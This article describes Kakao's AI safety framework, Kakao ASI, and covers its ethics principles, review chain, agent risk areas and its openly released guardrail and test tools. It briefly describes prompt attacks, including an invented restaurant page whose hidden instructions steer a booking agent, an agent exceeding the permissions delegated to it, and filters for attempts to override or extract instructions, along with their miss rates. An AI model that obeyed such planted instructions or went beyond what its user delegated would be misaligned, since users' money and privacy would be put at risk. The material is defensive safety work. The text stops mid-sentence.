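# The Kakao AI Safety Initiative

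## Kakao, its AI ethics principles and the launch of the initiative

The Kakao AI Safety Initiative, or Kakao ASI, is the South Korean internet company Kakao's framework for finding, assessing and responding to risks in the AI it builds and runs. Kakao announced it in October 2024, and by October 2026 it was running a second version, Kakao ASI 2.0, aimed at AI agents. "ASI" here refers to the initiative, not to artificial superintelligence, which is what it usually stands for elsewhere in the field.

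Most South Koreans know Kakao through KakaoTalk, a messenger that had 48.95 million monthly users in the country in December 2024, according to the company's annual environmental, social and governance (ESG) report (Kakao, 2025). Kakao took its present form in October 2014, when it merged with the web portal Daum. The group now also runs payments, a bank, taxi-hailing, maps, games, web comics and music streaming, and had revenue of 7.87 trillion won in 2024. Kakao argues in the same report that because its business is built on a nationwide messenger, protecting users or failing to protect them has very large social effects. An AI feature inside KakaoTalk has the same reach as the messenger.

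Kanana is Kakao's family of AI models and also the brand of the services that use them. Kakao introduced the name in October 2024 with language models in three sizes. In July 2026, it openly released two small Kanana-2 models (변, 2026, *카카오 카나나2, 안전성서 구글·알리바바 AI 제쳤다*).

### Safety frameworks and AI agents

A corporate AI safety framework is a company's written procedure for deciding whether an AI system is fit to release and to keep running. It sets out what reviewers should check, when in development they should check it, and who makes the final decision. Companies need such a framework partly because a team under pressure to ship a product is poorly placed to judge its risks alone. 장, 노 and colleagues, researchers at South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, link company efforts of this kind to growing worry about AI and a rising number of incidents.

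An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using outside data and services, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. Kakao's planned service 모두의 AI ("AI for everyone") is an example. 변 (2026), in *카카오, '모두의 AI' 연내 출시…MAU 500만명 목표*, reported that it would work inside KakaoTalk, taking a user's request and then searching, looking things up and making bookings, and that it was due for release by the end of 2026. Agents make safety review harder because a reviewer who checks answers one at a time would miss problems in the chain of actions. 박 (2026), in *카카오 "AI 윤리, 선언만으론 부족"…서비스 전 과정 위험 관리*, reported that Ha Jin-hwa, a senior manager in Kakao's AI Safety team, pointed out in October 2026 that a single answer can be fine while the chain of actions connected to it goes wrong.

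### From a charter to group-wide rules, 2018 to 2024

Kakao published its first written rules on AI, an algorithm ethics charter, in January 2018. Kakao says it was the first such charter from a Korean company. The opening clauses, still on Kakao's *AI Ethics* page, are short and general. Under them, algorithms should serve human wellbeing and not produce biased results, and Kakao should gather training data ethically, prevent anyone inside or outside the company from manipulating the algorithms, and explain them to users.

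Three amendments followed, covering inclusiveness (August 2019), children and teenagers (July 2020) and privacy (May 2022), according to the Kakao group's technology ethics report, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024). Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Launches 3rd Privacy Advisory Committee and Revises Algorithm Ethics Charter* reports that Kakao's Privacy Advisory Committee wrote the privacy amendment as the first act of its new term.

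The charter named nobody to check whether services complied with it. On 25 July 2022 Kakao set up a technology ethics committee for the group to do this, assess risks and make algorithms more transparent. Kakao (2022) named Lee Chae-young, the head of its technology division, as chair. Most of the other members were technology chiefs from affiliates such as Kakao Games and Kakao Pay, so the committee consisted largely of people responsible for building the technology it checked. Kakao also created a Human Rights and Tech Ethics Team to develop policy. It cited its social responsibilities as the reason for these changes and mentioned no particular incident.

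In March 2023 the committee reworked the charter into the group's guidelines for responsible AI, which have nine principles. The guidelines added human rights, a general duty to protect users, and readiness for side effects, but they have no separate principle for training data or for children, both of which had clauses in the charter. The charter stayed in use, and Kakao Mobility, the taxi-hailing affiliate, adopted both documents in 2024.

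Kakao then tried to turn the principles into questions that a project team could answer. It says it did not want the principles to remain declarations. Its self-check tool of November 2023 had 63 questions, arranged by stage of development, each tied to one or more of the nine principles.

In April 2024, Kakao reorganised the committee, which affiliates had used to share information and agree on a direction, into the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee. The subcommittee sets common policy for the group and is meant to identify risks in advance; Kakao calls it a "control tower". It has ten member companies, up from eight, and sits under the ESG committee of the CA Council, which coordinates Kakao's companies. Kakao's stated reason for the change was again broad, that society now expected more of technology companies.

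The subcommittee's most concrete product was a shorter checklist, agreed in June 2024, covering seven basic matters across four stages from planning to operation. Before an affiliate launches or updates an AI service, its head of technology ethics must complete the form, lawyers must review it and the chief executive must sign it. The affiliate then files it with the subcommittee. Kakao says the subcommittee stores the forms but does not mention any power to reject them. The real check is the chief executive's signature, which at least records who approved the decision. Kakao concedes that completing the checklist cannot guarantee that a service is free of risk.

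Also in April 2024, Kakao founded the AI Safety team, led by Kim Kyung-hoon, which later developed Kakao ASI. Kakao placed the team inside Kanana X, the division in charge of its AI services, so the team works close to the products it reviews. In 2024 the same executive, Lee Sang-ho, led Kanana X and chaired the new subcommittee, the group's AI ethics body.

### The ten principles

Kakao added a clause in the autumn of 2024, bringing the guidelines to ten principles. The table groups the principles by subject and condenses the wording in Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* and the Korean original.

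| Asks for | Principle | What Kakao undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | Social ethics | To keep all AI work within society's ethics and pursue human benefit and happiness |
| Fairness | Inclusiveness | To aim for equal use of its AI by everyone, regardless of age or disability |
| Fairness | Human rights | To respect human rights throughout, and prepare for cases where AI leaves people's rights unprotected |
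| Fairness | Non-discrimination and non-bias | To guard against discrimination and biased decisions over gender, race, origin or religion |
| Openness | Transparency | To tell users what a service uses AI for, how, and with what risks, within a limit |
| Security and privacy | Security, safety and independence | To defend systems and data against attack and misuse, and plan for malfunctions |
| Security and privacy | Privacy | To protect users' privacy in development and use, with procedures that follow the law |
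| Protection of users | User protection | To build legally required protections into its AI and keep checking that they work |
| Protection of users | Vigilance against side effects | To admit that AI is imperfect and prepare for social results that its designers did not intend |
| Protection of users | User agency | To try to prevent excessive dependence on AI and uses that threaten people's safety |

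Kakao introduced its own ordering of the principles together with the tenth. Social ethics is at the top as the "universal" principle, inclusiveness and human rights form an upper tier, and the other seven form a middle tier. The tiers run from general values to detailed practice. Kakao does not state that a higher principle overrides a lower one, so the ordering is little help to a team when, for example, privacy and security conflict.

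### The late addition on user agency

Kakao's English texts variously call the tenth principle user agency, user autonomy and user subjectivity. In it, Kakao promises to try to keep people from relying on AI so heavily that they lose autonomy, and to try to prevent uses that threaten their physical, mental or social safety.

Kakao had a more specific reason for this clause than for the earlier steps. It refers to cases, which it does not identify, in which flaws in the technology and users' over-dependence had combined to endanger human life. Work on a policy for healthier contact between people and AI began in the first half of 2024, and Kakao drew up the clause in consultation with the Korean Society of AI Ethics. In a statement that Kakao (2024) published, Byeon Sun-yong, a professor of ethics education who helped write the clause and so was not a neutral judge of it, called it a crucial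 response to over-dependence and obsession in AI services.

The technology ethics report says in one place that Kakao created the clause in October 2024, but in another it lists the addition under November. Kakao may have adopted the text in October and published it in November. Ha Jin-hwa presented the clause on 25 November at the United Nations Forum on Business and Human Rights in Geneva.

Kakao does not tie the clause to any of its own products, but the clause plainly applies to Kanana, a service the company unveiled in October 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Unveils New AI Brand 'Kanana'... Aiming for Hyper-Personalized Services* (2024) reported that Kanana was to be an "AI mate" that remembers a user's conversations, and that chief executive Chung Shin-a wanted it to take account of the emotions in them. People may come to rely on an assistant that does this well.

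### How far the principles bind

Kakao's transparency principle commits it to keeping users informed of the purpose, use and risks of AI in a service, but the next sentence says it will explain these things in good faith "to the extent that it does not impair corporate competitiveness". That sentence appears to describe how Kakao will carry out the whole commitment, in which case the limit covers everything. On a narrower reading, Kakao must always disclose that it is using AI and what the risks are, and may withhold only the details of how the AI works. Kakao alone decides when an explanation would harm its competitiveness. The charter's clause on explaining algorithms contains the same limit, so the wording is deliberate.

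Despite the exception, Kakao Mobility published an account in 2022 of how its taxi dispatch system works, although dispatch rules are surely of interest to competitors. Other companies also find openness difficult. 장 and colleagues cite a worldwide survey by Accenture and Stanford University in which companies had done most about privacy and data governance, and conclude that transparency and fairness need more work.

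The user agency principle has no such exception, but it binds Kakao less because it only commits the company to make an effort. Kakao does not define excessive dependence or say how it would measure it, so it is hard to see what would count as a breach. The privacy principle is firmer, mostly because it refers to existing legal duties. Adding user agency to the mandatory checklist would have given it some force, but the subcommittee had settled the checklist in June 2024, months before the clause existed. It is unclear whether a later edition included it. The idea reappears in SPIRIT, the set of principles Kakao was finishing in October 2026. According to 박, Ha spoke of moving beyond declarations to a system for reviewing risk when presenting that work. Kakao had given much the same reason for its self-check tool three years earlier.

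### The announcement of October 2024

Kakao presented the initiative at if(kakao), its developer conference, which ran from 22 to 24 October 2024 at the company's AI Campus in Yongin, south of Seoul. Chung opened the event on the 22nd by presenting the Kanana brand, and Kakao issued its statement on Kakao ASI on the 23rd. Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* (2024) attributes the statement to the company and names no individual presenter.

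Kakao launched the initiative when observers rated it behind its rival Naver in AI and its founder was in detention. Chung responded by concentrating on AI services for Kakao's 50 million users instead of competing on models alone. Five months before the launch, at the AI Seoul Summit, Kakao had joined Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Naver and others in a pledge on the safe use of AI. Kim Kyung-hoon explained the timing by saying that generative AI had reached the general public in 2024 and that Kakao expected its effects on society to grow.

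Kakao described the initiative as comprehensive guidelines with three parts:

- The ethical principles are the group's guidelines for responsible AI, which Kakao addresses to developers and users.
- The risk management cycle is a repeated round of identifying, assessing and responding to risks, from a system's design through to its updates.
- AI risk governance is the structure for decisions, with three levels: the AI Safety team, the committee for company-wide risk, and top management.

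The first part therefore predated the initiative. The initiative started with nine or ten principles, depending on which date for the user agency clause is right. The new parts were the cycle, the chain of decision and a broad definition of risk, which covers harm caused by people as well as by AI, including harm from negligence or simple mistakes.

Kakao's directors seem to have taken up the framework after its public announcement. The AI risk management system appears once in Kakao's list of 2024 business for the board's ESG committee, as a training session on 12 December, seven weeks after the announcement. By the end of that year Kakao reported that it had begun to apply Kakao ASI, and Kim planned to extend this groundwork to the company's various AI models and services in 2025.

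## How a risk is identified, reviewed and decided

Kakao appears to have published only summaries of Kakao ASI, not the framework itself. The fullest summary takes up a few pages of the June 2025 ESG report, and a web page and the launch statement cover the same ground more briefly. The summaries are detailed enough to reconstruct the steps of a review and who makes the decisions, but not the criteria that reviewers apply.

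### The risk management cycle

Kakao repeats the cycle of identification, assessment and response before and after launch, so a fault found in a running service should start a new round. In Asia Economy's *Kakao Shares AI Ethics Policy at International Event*, Ha Jin-hwa, then in the Human Rights and Tech Ethics Team, described an older, simpler routine of identifying risks, setting priorities and fixing problems. Kakao ASI added a grade for each risk and a rule about release.

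Identification starts from the cause. A technical risk comes from the AI system, and an ethical risk comes from the people who develop, deploy or use it. Kakao divides each of them in two:

| Cause | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Model limitations (short-term) | The system gives incomplete or inaccurate results |
| The AI | Model autonomy (long-term) | The system behaves unpredictably as it becomes more advanced |
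| People | Malicious use (intentional) | Someone uses the system for unethical purposes |
| People | Negligence (unintentional) | Someone is careless or manages the system badly, without meaning harm |

In the Korean edition, Kakao calls the second of these risks "uncontrollability", which is a good deal stronger than "model autonomy".

"Ethical" has an unusually wide meaning here. It covers the risk created when an engineer forgets to restrict access to a database, which most people would call a mistake. Sorting risks by cause is useful mainly because the remedies differ. Retraining may fix an inaccurate model but does nothing about a careless employee. Many failures, however, have two causes. When a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to commit a crime, the user's malice and the model's weakness both contribute, and Kakao has not explained how reviewers should classify such a case.

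Kakao assesses risk with safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to bring out harmful or unexpected behaviour. Reviewers then rate the risk low, moderate or high. If the rating is high, Kakao retrains the model or adds controls and assesses it again. It releases the model only once the rating is moderate or lower.

This is the closest thing to a hard rule in Kakao ASI. Its strictness depends on where Kakao draws the line between moderate and high risk, which it has not published. As written, the rule requires no action on a moderate risk before release.

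### One service's path through review

The release rule applies to models. Services, which put a model inside a product, have their own review procedure. Kakao's guideline for generative AI services requires this review before use or launch.

Suppose a team is building a new assistant for KakaoTalk users. During design, the team works through a self-check questionnaire on minimum requirements such as security and personal data protection. It then applies to the AI Safety team for a review and meets the reviewers to explain the service. AI Safety consults the privacy, legal, security, external affairs, and public relations and branding departments. According to 박, Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI Safety, told the if(kakao) conference on 13 October 2026 that no single department could identify and judge AI risks alone.

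AI Safety sends the team a written opinion and its safety test results. The team then changes the service, and they repeat this process if necessary until AI Safety gives a final opinion.

The review of a tool that only Kakao's employees will use can end once the team has made the required changes. For a public service, the team also submits the Checklist for Safe AI, a form that the ethics subcommittee introduced in 2024, and the case goes to the enterprise risk management (ERM) committee and then to top executives for confirmation. Kim similarly said that AI Safety reports upwards when the risk has fallen to an acceptable level, and that Kakao releases the service after the company-wide risk organisation approves it.

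Kim did not define "acceptable". Public relations staff take part in the review, so it may cover harm to Kakao's reputation as well as harm to users, and these harms can require different changes.

### Who decides

Kakao ASI has three levels of decision:

- The AI Safety team identifies, assesses and responds to risks. It also looks out for new kinds of risk and updates the framework when it finds one.
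- The ERM committee, which reports directly to the chief executive, reviews the safety results and decides which matters need a decision from management.
- The chief executive approves the release.

Kakao's descriptions differ slightly on who approves. In describing its service reviews, Kakao says the ERM committee "reviews and approves" a public service. In describing the framework, it says the committee reviews the findings, while management and the chief executive approve the model. Probably the committee and management both have to agree, with the chief executive having the last word.

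The AI Safety team can demand changes to an internal tool. On a public service, it advises people who can overrule it, and Kakao describes no procedure for when the team objects but the executives want to launch. Everyone in the review chain works for Kakao, and the person at the top is also responsible for the company's commercial results. Kakao says the board's ESG Committee reviews and approves non-financial risks in general, but mentions no role for it in releasing a particular model or service.

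The top level may soon change because Kakao plans to spin off a new company, Kakao AI, to run its AI business and KakaoTalk. Financial News' *Former Minister and Tax Chief Join Kakao AI's First Board* (2026) reports that Chung Shin-a, Kakao's chief executive, will be one of Kakao AI's seven directors. The shareholders' meeting is due on 17 December 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Former KTCorporation CTO Oh Seung-pil Joins Kakao AI as Outside Director*). It is not yet clear whether the new company will keep the same committee and order of approval.

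### The ethics subcommittee and its advisers

The group's ethics subcommittee is not part of this chain and does not decide whether Kakao may release a service. Its members work each month with the heads of technology ethics at the main affiliates, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist*. By July 2026 it had become the AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee, chaired by Kakao vice president Kim Se-woong.

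A Kakao team must complete the subcommittee's checklist before the ERM committee will consider a public service. Kakao (2025) told a United Nations forum that one of the checklist's main references is the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's tool for assessing AI's effects on human rights.

In 2026 the subcommittee acquired a panel of outside advisers. Lee (2026), in *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics*, names seven:

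- Kim Myung-ju, director of the Korea AI Safety Institute
- Lee Min-seok, who teaches software at Kookmin University
- Lee Sang-wook, a philosopher at Hanyang University
- Lee Won-tae, who holds a special professorship at Kookmin
- Byeon Sun-yong, a specialist in ethics education at Seoul National University of Education
- Yoo Jae-yeon, who teaches social innovation at Hanyang as an adjunct
- Jeong Byung-soo, head of the UNICEF L&D Center

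The panel held an opening meeting in June and its first regular meeting on 29 July. Kakao promised to use the panel's recommendations in internal policy and to publish its activities.

Kim Se-woong spoke of the panel's "independent perspectives". None of its seven members works for Kakao, but at least two have ties to the company's safety work. Byeon helped Kakao write its user agency principle in 2024, and Kim Myung-ju's institute evaluates Kakao's AI jointly with the company. The panel advises on policy, and Kakao has not stated any role for it in reviewing individual services.

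### Services that miss the full review

Kakao's ESG report makes review compulsory for every generative AI service. In October 2026 Kakao conceded that this is hard to achieve. According to 박, it recognises that putting every service through the whole process is not easy, so it distributes guidance in advance to reduce risks before any review. The guidance has five parts:

- the Checklist for Safe AI
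- a policy on employees' use of generative AI
- a guideline for developing generative AI services
- a guideline on transparency, which stresses telling users about AI in advance and labelling its output
- a guideline on the safe use of AI in development

The admission matters because the checklist and guidelines leave much of the judgement to the people building the service, and the separate AI Safety team exists to check that judgement. The subcommittee's rules still require the checklist, so a service that misses the full review should at least have a completed one.

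Kakao has not explained how it chooses which services get the full process. A sensible rule would send the riskiest ones to AI Safety and release a simple text summariser after a checklist, but someone would first have to judge each service's risk. Kim said demand for the guidelines was growing and that Kakao would keep improving them.

### Version 2.0

Kim presented Kakao ASI 2.0 in the same talk. The new version is still based on the ethical principles and follows the same cycle of identification, assessment and response. The main change is to the list of risks. Kakao now defines three types, containing five risks and twelve detailed risks. It writes a separate test scenario for each risk and is preparing guidelines on technical countermeasures. 박's report does not name the types or the risks, so it is hard to tell how they relate to the four kinds of risk in the first version.

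Kakao made the revision because agents take actions. Kim said that checking a chatbot's responses is enough, but that for an agent Kakao needs a mechanism to detect at each step whether it has gone beyond what the user delegated to it. He promised to build such measures and apply them to services as soon as possible. In October 2026, Kakao had a scheme for classifying agents' risks but was still working on the technology to detect them in operation.

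Ha Jin-hwa spoke at the same conference about managing agents and divided the subject into five areas. Kakao has published little beyond their names, so the explanations here are partly interpretation:

- Control is about who is in charge, and whether a person can step in or stop the agent.
- Goals are what the agent is trying to achieve, which may drift away from what the user asked for.
- Permissions are what the agent may do and which data it may open.
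- Referenced resources are the outside information and services on which the agent relies.
- Interaction is the agent's dealings with others, presumably both people and other AI systems.

Kakao matches these areas with responses such as human oversight, emergency controls, limits on permissions and data protection.

Kim's five risks and Ha's five areas may be the same list, since both speakers belong to the AI Safety team and spoke on the same day. But neither 박's reports nor Kakao's announcement equates them. Kim's risks also belong to a hierarchy, with types above and detailed risks below, while Ha presented her areas without one. Until Kakao publishes the names of the five risks, it is safer to treat the lists as separate.

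### SPIRIT, NORMA and the new checklist

Ha's areas are part of a wider revision of Kakao's ethics policy, which the subcommittee and its advisers drafted by early October 2026. The advisers checked the drafts against Korean and foreign norms, and Kakao's safety, privacy, security and service departments checked whether the drafts would work in practice.

SPIRIT, Kakao's new set of six ethical principles, covers safety, privacy, inclusion, responsibility, user agency, and transparency together with trustworthiness. Human rights and non-discrimination had their own clauses in the ten earlier principles but have no separate headings in SPIRIT, although Ha said that Kakao puts human dignity at the centre. Kakao has not made clear whether the ten earlier principles still apply.

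NORMA is the scheme for putting SPIRIT into practice. 박 describes it as a series of steps, based on shared responsibility, that turn the principles into everyday work. Kakao bases it on the three values and seven principles in South Korea's national AI ethics principles. This is rather abstract, and most of the practical content is in the checklist.

The AI ethics implementation checklist has three stages. A team first identifies the attributes of its service, then screens it for risks, and finally checks the necessary controls and reaches a verdict. Kakao is adding questions about children that draw on the "5Cs", a classification of online risks to children that it attributes to the OECD and UNICEF. The new questions supplement a separate checklist on protecting children and teenagers, which Kakao has used since 2025.

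Ha wants this work to start at the planning stage. For each action an agent can take, the team should decide which data and permissions it needs and where a person should supervise. Those limits then become the standard for development and testing, and reviewers use them to decide what to check before release.

On 13 October Ha said that SPIRIT, NORMA and the checklist were in the last phase of internal and external review. On 15 October 2026 Kakao announced the end of the year as the date for applying the checklist. As of early December, Kakao does not appear to have announced that the checklist is in use. It has also not said whether the new checklist will replace the Checklist for Safe AI or be used alongside it.

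### An illustration: booking a restaurant

Kakao has not published a completed checklist, so the following example is invented. It concerns an agent in KakaoTalk that books restaurant tables.

At the first stage, the team describes the service in writing. Besides answering questions, the agent can read the chat in which friends agreed on an evening, see the user's location, make a reservation on another company's site and pay a deposit. Teenagers may use it.

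At the second stage, the team screens these attributes for risk. An agent that merely listed restaurants might need little further checking. This one can spend money and read private messages, including those of friends who never chose to use it, so it needs a closer look. At the third stage, the team checks whether it has a suitable control for each risk. Using Ha's five areas, the result might look like this:

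| Area | What could go wrong | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The user changes her mind but cannot stop the booking | A stop button that works until the agent confirms the table |
| Goals | The agent takes the first free table, although she asked for somewhere quiet | The agent shows its choice before booking |
| Permissions | The agent pays a deposit, although she asked only for suggestions | She must approve every payment |
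| Referenced resources | A restaurant's web page contains hidden instructions to order the dearest menu | The agent treats web pages as information and never as commands |
| Interaction | The agent passes details from the private chat to the restaurant's booking system | The agent sends only a name, a time and the number of guests |

If the agent can pay without asking, the service should be judged not ready. The deposit example also shows why Kim wants checks at every step. The agent finds a good table, correctly reads that the restaurant requires a deposit, and pays the right amount. A reviewer looking at each step alone might see nothing wrong, even though the user never asked for a booking.

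### What Kakao discloses about its reviews

Kakao describes its procedures in two series of reports. One is a technology ethics report, which the group has published every year since 2023. The 2024 edition presents the new policies and 40 activities by the subcommittee and affiliates, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency*. The 2025 edition covers the subcommittee's monthly work, the checklist for protecting children, practices at the affiliates, and a training video that employees can watch on an internal platform, according to Digital Today.

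Kakao explained the path of a review and the three levels of decision in its ESG report, now called a sustainability report. In *Kakao Publishes Sustainability Report*, Lee (2026) identifies an openly released safety filter as the main AI safety achievement in the June 2026 edition.

Most of this information concerns bodies, documents and events. Kakao's page about group goals, *A Better World Created by Technology and People*, lists the operation of the ethics committee among the company's joint initiatives and achievements for 2025. The ESG report of June 2025 does not give the number of AI services that Kakao reviewed, changed because of a review, or stopped. Press accounts of the later reports do not mention such figures either.

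Kakao does publish figures like these on other subjects. In the same ESG report, it says it surveyed 44 services for accessibility to people with disabilities in 2024 and found 5,472 improvements to make. It could publish an equivalent figure for AI without revealing trade secrets. It may not have done so partly because it did not select technology ethics as one of the report's four most important issues, which were user protection, privacy and security, climate change and risk management. An outside firm, BSI Korea, checked the data in most of the report, but this covered only what Kakao chose to report. Without figures on AI reviews, an outsider cannot tell how often the AI Safety team has changed or delayed a launch.

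## Guardrails and safety tests for Kanana models, and the use of OpenAI's models

Outsiders can learn little about Kakao's reviews, but they can examine some of the tools used in them because Kakao has openly released its safety filters and a test dataset. Other developers have tried the filters and got worse results than Kakao did.

### How a guardrail model works

A guardrail model is a separate model that checks users' messages to an AI system or the system's replies. Kakao's guardrails take a user's message (in one case, together with the AI's reply) and return a single label, either "safe", or "unsafe" with a code for the kind of risk. The service then lets the message through, blocks it or shows a warning.

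Kakao's *AI's self-protection system*, a technical account of these models, gives the example of a user who asks how to steal a friend's belongings. The request counts as unsafe. If the AI explains how, the whole exchange is unsafe too, but if it refuses, the exchange is safe.

Kakao checks both requests and replies because a user can get a model to disguise a harmful answer in innocent words, which a filter on replies alone would miss. It uses language models as filters because a small change of spelling defeats a list of banned words. The drawback is that a service that checks both sides runs a model three times for every answer, so the filters have to be small and fast.

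Kakao warns that a "safe" label means only that the message fits none of the categories on the model's list.

Every filter makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some harmful messages and raises false alarms over harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and that a filter flags 110 messages, 90 of them rightly. Its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is 90%. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 82%. Developers often combine the two in an F1 score:

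F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here F1 is 0.86, and a perfect filter would score 1. F1 does not measure how often the filter blocks harmless messages, which is 20 times in 900 here, or about 2%.

Making a filter stricter usually catches more harm but also causes more false alarms. For its filter against prompt attacks, Kakao decided that blocking an ordinary user was worse than missing an attack, and planned to adjust the balance in later updates. Missing some attacks was tolerable because another of Kakao's models can still stop a harmful reply, but a developer who installs only the attack filter does not have that protection.

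### The three Kanana Safeguard models

Kakao released three guardrail models in May 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Kakao (2025) said it was the first Korean company to do this. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the models, including commercially.

| Model | What it reads | What it detects | Size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | The user's message, with or without the AI's reply | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation | 8 billion |
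| Kanana Safeguard-Siren | The user's message | Adult-only subjects, requests for professional advice, personal information, intellectual property | 8 billion |
| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | The user's message | Attempts to override an AI system's instructions or extract them | 2.1 billion |

Siren is unusual because it flags questions that are often innocent. Kakao's example is a user who asks whether soju, a Korean spirit, will disinfect an injured hand. The user is doing nothing wrong, but a bad answer could hurt them, so the service may want to show a warning whatever the AI replies.

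Kakao built most of the training data itself, from human-labelled Korean examples and synthetic ones. Kakao included safe replies to harmful questions so that the main model would not classify every mention of a crime as dangerous. Data for the attack filter was harder to find because none of the public datasets that Kakao could use commercially were in Korean. Kakao tried translating them with language models, but the attacks in the text disrupted the translation. It then used conventional machine translation, discarded or redid examples whose meaning had changed, and had specialists write examples of the missing types of attack.

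*Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a summary by the hosting company Featherless AI, gives the main model an F1 of 0.946 on Kakao's own Korean test set. It outscored Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o. Featherless AI's *Kanana Safeguard-Siren* gives Siren 0.926, against 0.862 for GPT-4o, 0.692 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.652 for ShieldGemma. Siren's categories partly follow Korean law, so filters built around other lists of risks were at a disadvantage. Kakao also reports in its technical account that the attack filter beat foreign models, but gives no figures.

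### What other developers found

*SGuard-v1* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares Kakao's filters with Samsung SDS's. The researchers work for Samsung SDS, so they had an interest in the result. On their private Korean test of harmful content, Kakao's main model scored 0.896, almost the same as Samsung's 0.900 and higher than Llama Guard 4's 0.827. On five English tests, it averaged 0.76, compared with Samsung's 0.83. Kakao's claim to be strong in Korean is therefore fairly well supported for harmful content.

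It holds up less well for prompt attacks. These are the Samsung team's averages on three Korean sets of attacks, with a separate check on ordinary harmless questions:

| Filter | F1 | Attacks missed | False alarms in the attack tests | False alarms on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung SGuard | 0.86 | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.64 | 34% | 54% | 2% |
| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | 0.63 | 40% | 28% | 5% |
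| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | 0.49 | 64% | 6% | 0% |

Kakao's filter missed 40% of attacks, roughly what one would expect from a filter tuned to avoid false alarms. But it also raised the most false alarms on ordinary questions, the mistake Kakao most wanted to avoid.

The main model has a similar weakness. Mozilla.ai, which makes software for running guardrails, reports on its page *Kanana Safeguard* that the model wrongly flagged 49% and 59% of the prompts in two collections of harmless questions. Both collections are in English and contain questions chosen to sound dangerous, so the rates in everyday Korean use should be much lower.

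Some harmless Korean phrases can trigger a safety filter. "Drug gimbap", for example, is a popular snack, so called because people find it addictive, and a filter that interprets the name literally will block harmless questions about it. MarkrAI's *ksafeguard-8b* describes a rival filter, built on one of Kakao's own Kanana models, that is meant to avoid such errors. MarkrAI reports that its filter had a false alarm rate of 12.4% on harmless Korean prompts, compared with 31.4% for the next best filter it tested, which was not Kakao's. MarkrAI created both the test and the winning model, but its result is consistent with Mozilla.ai's.

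### Where the filters are in use

Kakao said in both November 2025 and June 2026, in similar words, that Kanana Safeguard runs across its major AI services. It did not name the services either time, so a KakaoTalk user cannot tell which features have the filter.

Featherless AI notes that the main Kanana Safeguard model does not keep track of a conversation over several turns. It also classifies only text, so Kakao will need other tools for the step-by-step checks it has promised for AI agents.

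In June 2026 Kakao found a route to customers outside the company. It signed a memorandum of understanding with KT Cloud, a cloud computing provider, on 25 June. Kakao (2026) set out three stages:

- Kakao puts Safeguard, its system for evaluating models and its red-teaming system on KT Cloud's AI platform.
- The companies test and refine the tools on real customers' uses.
- They build a joint platform for managing AI safety tools.

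According to 김 (2026), in *kt클라우드-카카오, 안전한 공공·금융 AI 만든다*, KT Cloud will begin with RAG Suite 2.0, an AI product for public bodies that looks up documents before it answers. Customers' feedback and operating data are to be used in the later platform. Public bodies may notice false alarms that Kakao's own tests miss, which would make the agreement useful to Kakao as well as to KT Cloud.

### From hand scoring to an evaluation platform

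Guardrails work while a service is running, but Kakao also needs to know how the underlying model behaves before the service launches. Its staff used to send test prompts to each model, collect the answers, and score them by hand. That became impractical as models and services multiplied, so Kakao built its own system, provisionally called the Kakao AI Safety Evaluation Platform.

According to 박, development teams use the results as a reference, and the company keeps the logs to guide later decisions. Kakao has not explained how a score on the platform becomes a low, moderate or high risk rating.

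The platform uses two datasets. Kakao wrote one itself, based on Korean society and the features of its services. It built the other, AssurAI, with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a Korean standards and testing body, and the university KAIST. They released AssurAI openly in November 2025.

### What AssurAI tests

AssurAI has 11,480 entries covering 35 risks. Lim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AssurAI*, adapted 30 of the risks from one existing classification and five from another, choosing those that mattered in Korea and that they could turn into test questions. They sort them into six groups:

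- harmful and violent content
- harm between people, such as harassment and hate speech
- sensitive and adult content
- misinformation and manipulation
- illegal and unethical activities
- socioeconomic and cognitive risks

The last group includes over-reliance on AI and the loss of users' autonomy, the concerns behind Kakao's user agency principle. This kind of test can show whether a model's answers encourage dependence, but not whether someone has come to depend on an assistant after months of use.

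| Output tested | Approximate share | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 83% | 9,560 |
| Images | 10% | 1,160 |
| Video | 4% | 430 |
| Audio | 3% | 330 |

The prompts come in eight forms. A third of the prompts are plain questions, while others ask the model to play a role, or lead it towards a risky subject over several turns. Safety scores can vary widely by form. In a small trial of Google's Veo 2.0 video generator, the average score was 4.06 out of 5 for plain questions but 2.44 for role-play, although only 16 role-play results counted.

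KAIST's specialists wrote about a tenth of the entries as examples to follow, and the data company Selectstar used trained crowdworkers to produce the rest. Three people labelled each entry independently, and outside experts checked for errors. Kakao tested the dataset on commercial models and reported the results so that the others could improve it. Three of the paper's authors work for Kakao, including Kim Kyung-hoon of the AI Safety team.

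AssurAI has 1,000 entries for discriminatory activities and 900 for privacy violations, far more than for most risks, so these two categories weigh heavily in any simple average over all entries. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that AssurAI is fixed at one point in time and that people disagree about what is harmful.

### The August 2026 test of Kanana-2

Kakao published its best-known results from the platform on 18 August 2026. It had tested two small Kanana-2 models, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, on AssurAI's 9,560 text entries. Another AI model scored the answers against fixed criteria. The comparison was with Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models of similar size, and Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation* gives the overall scores:

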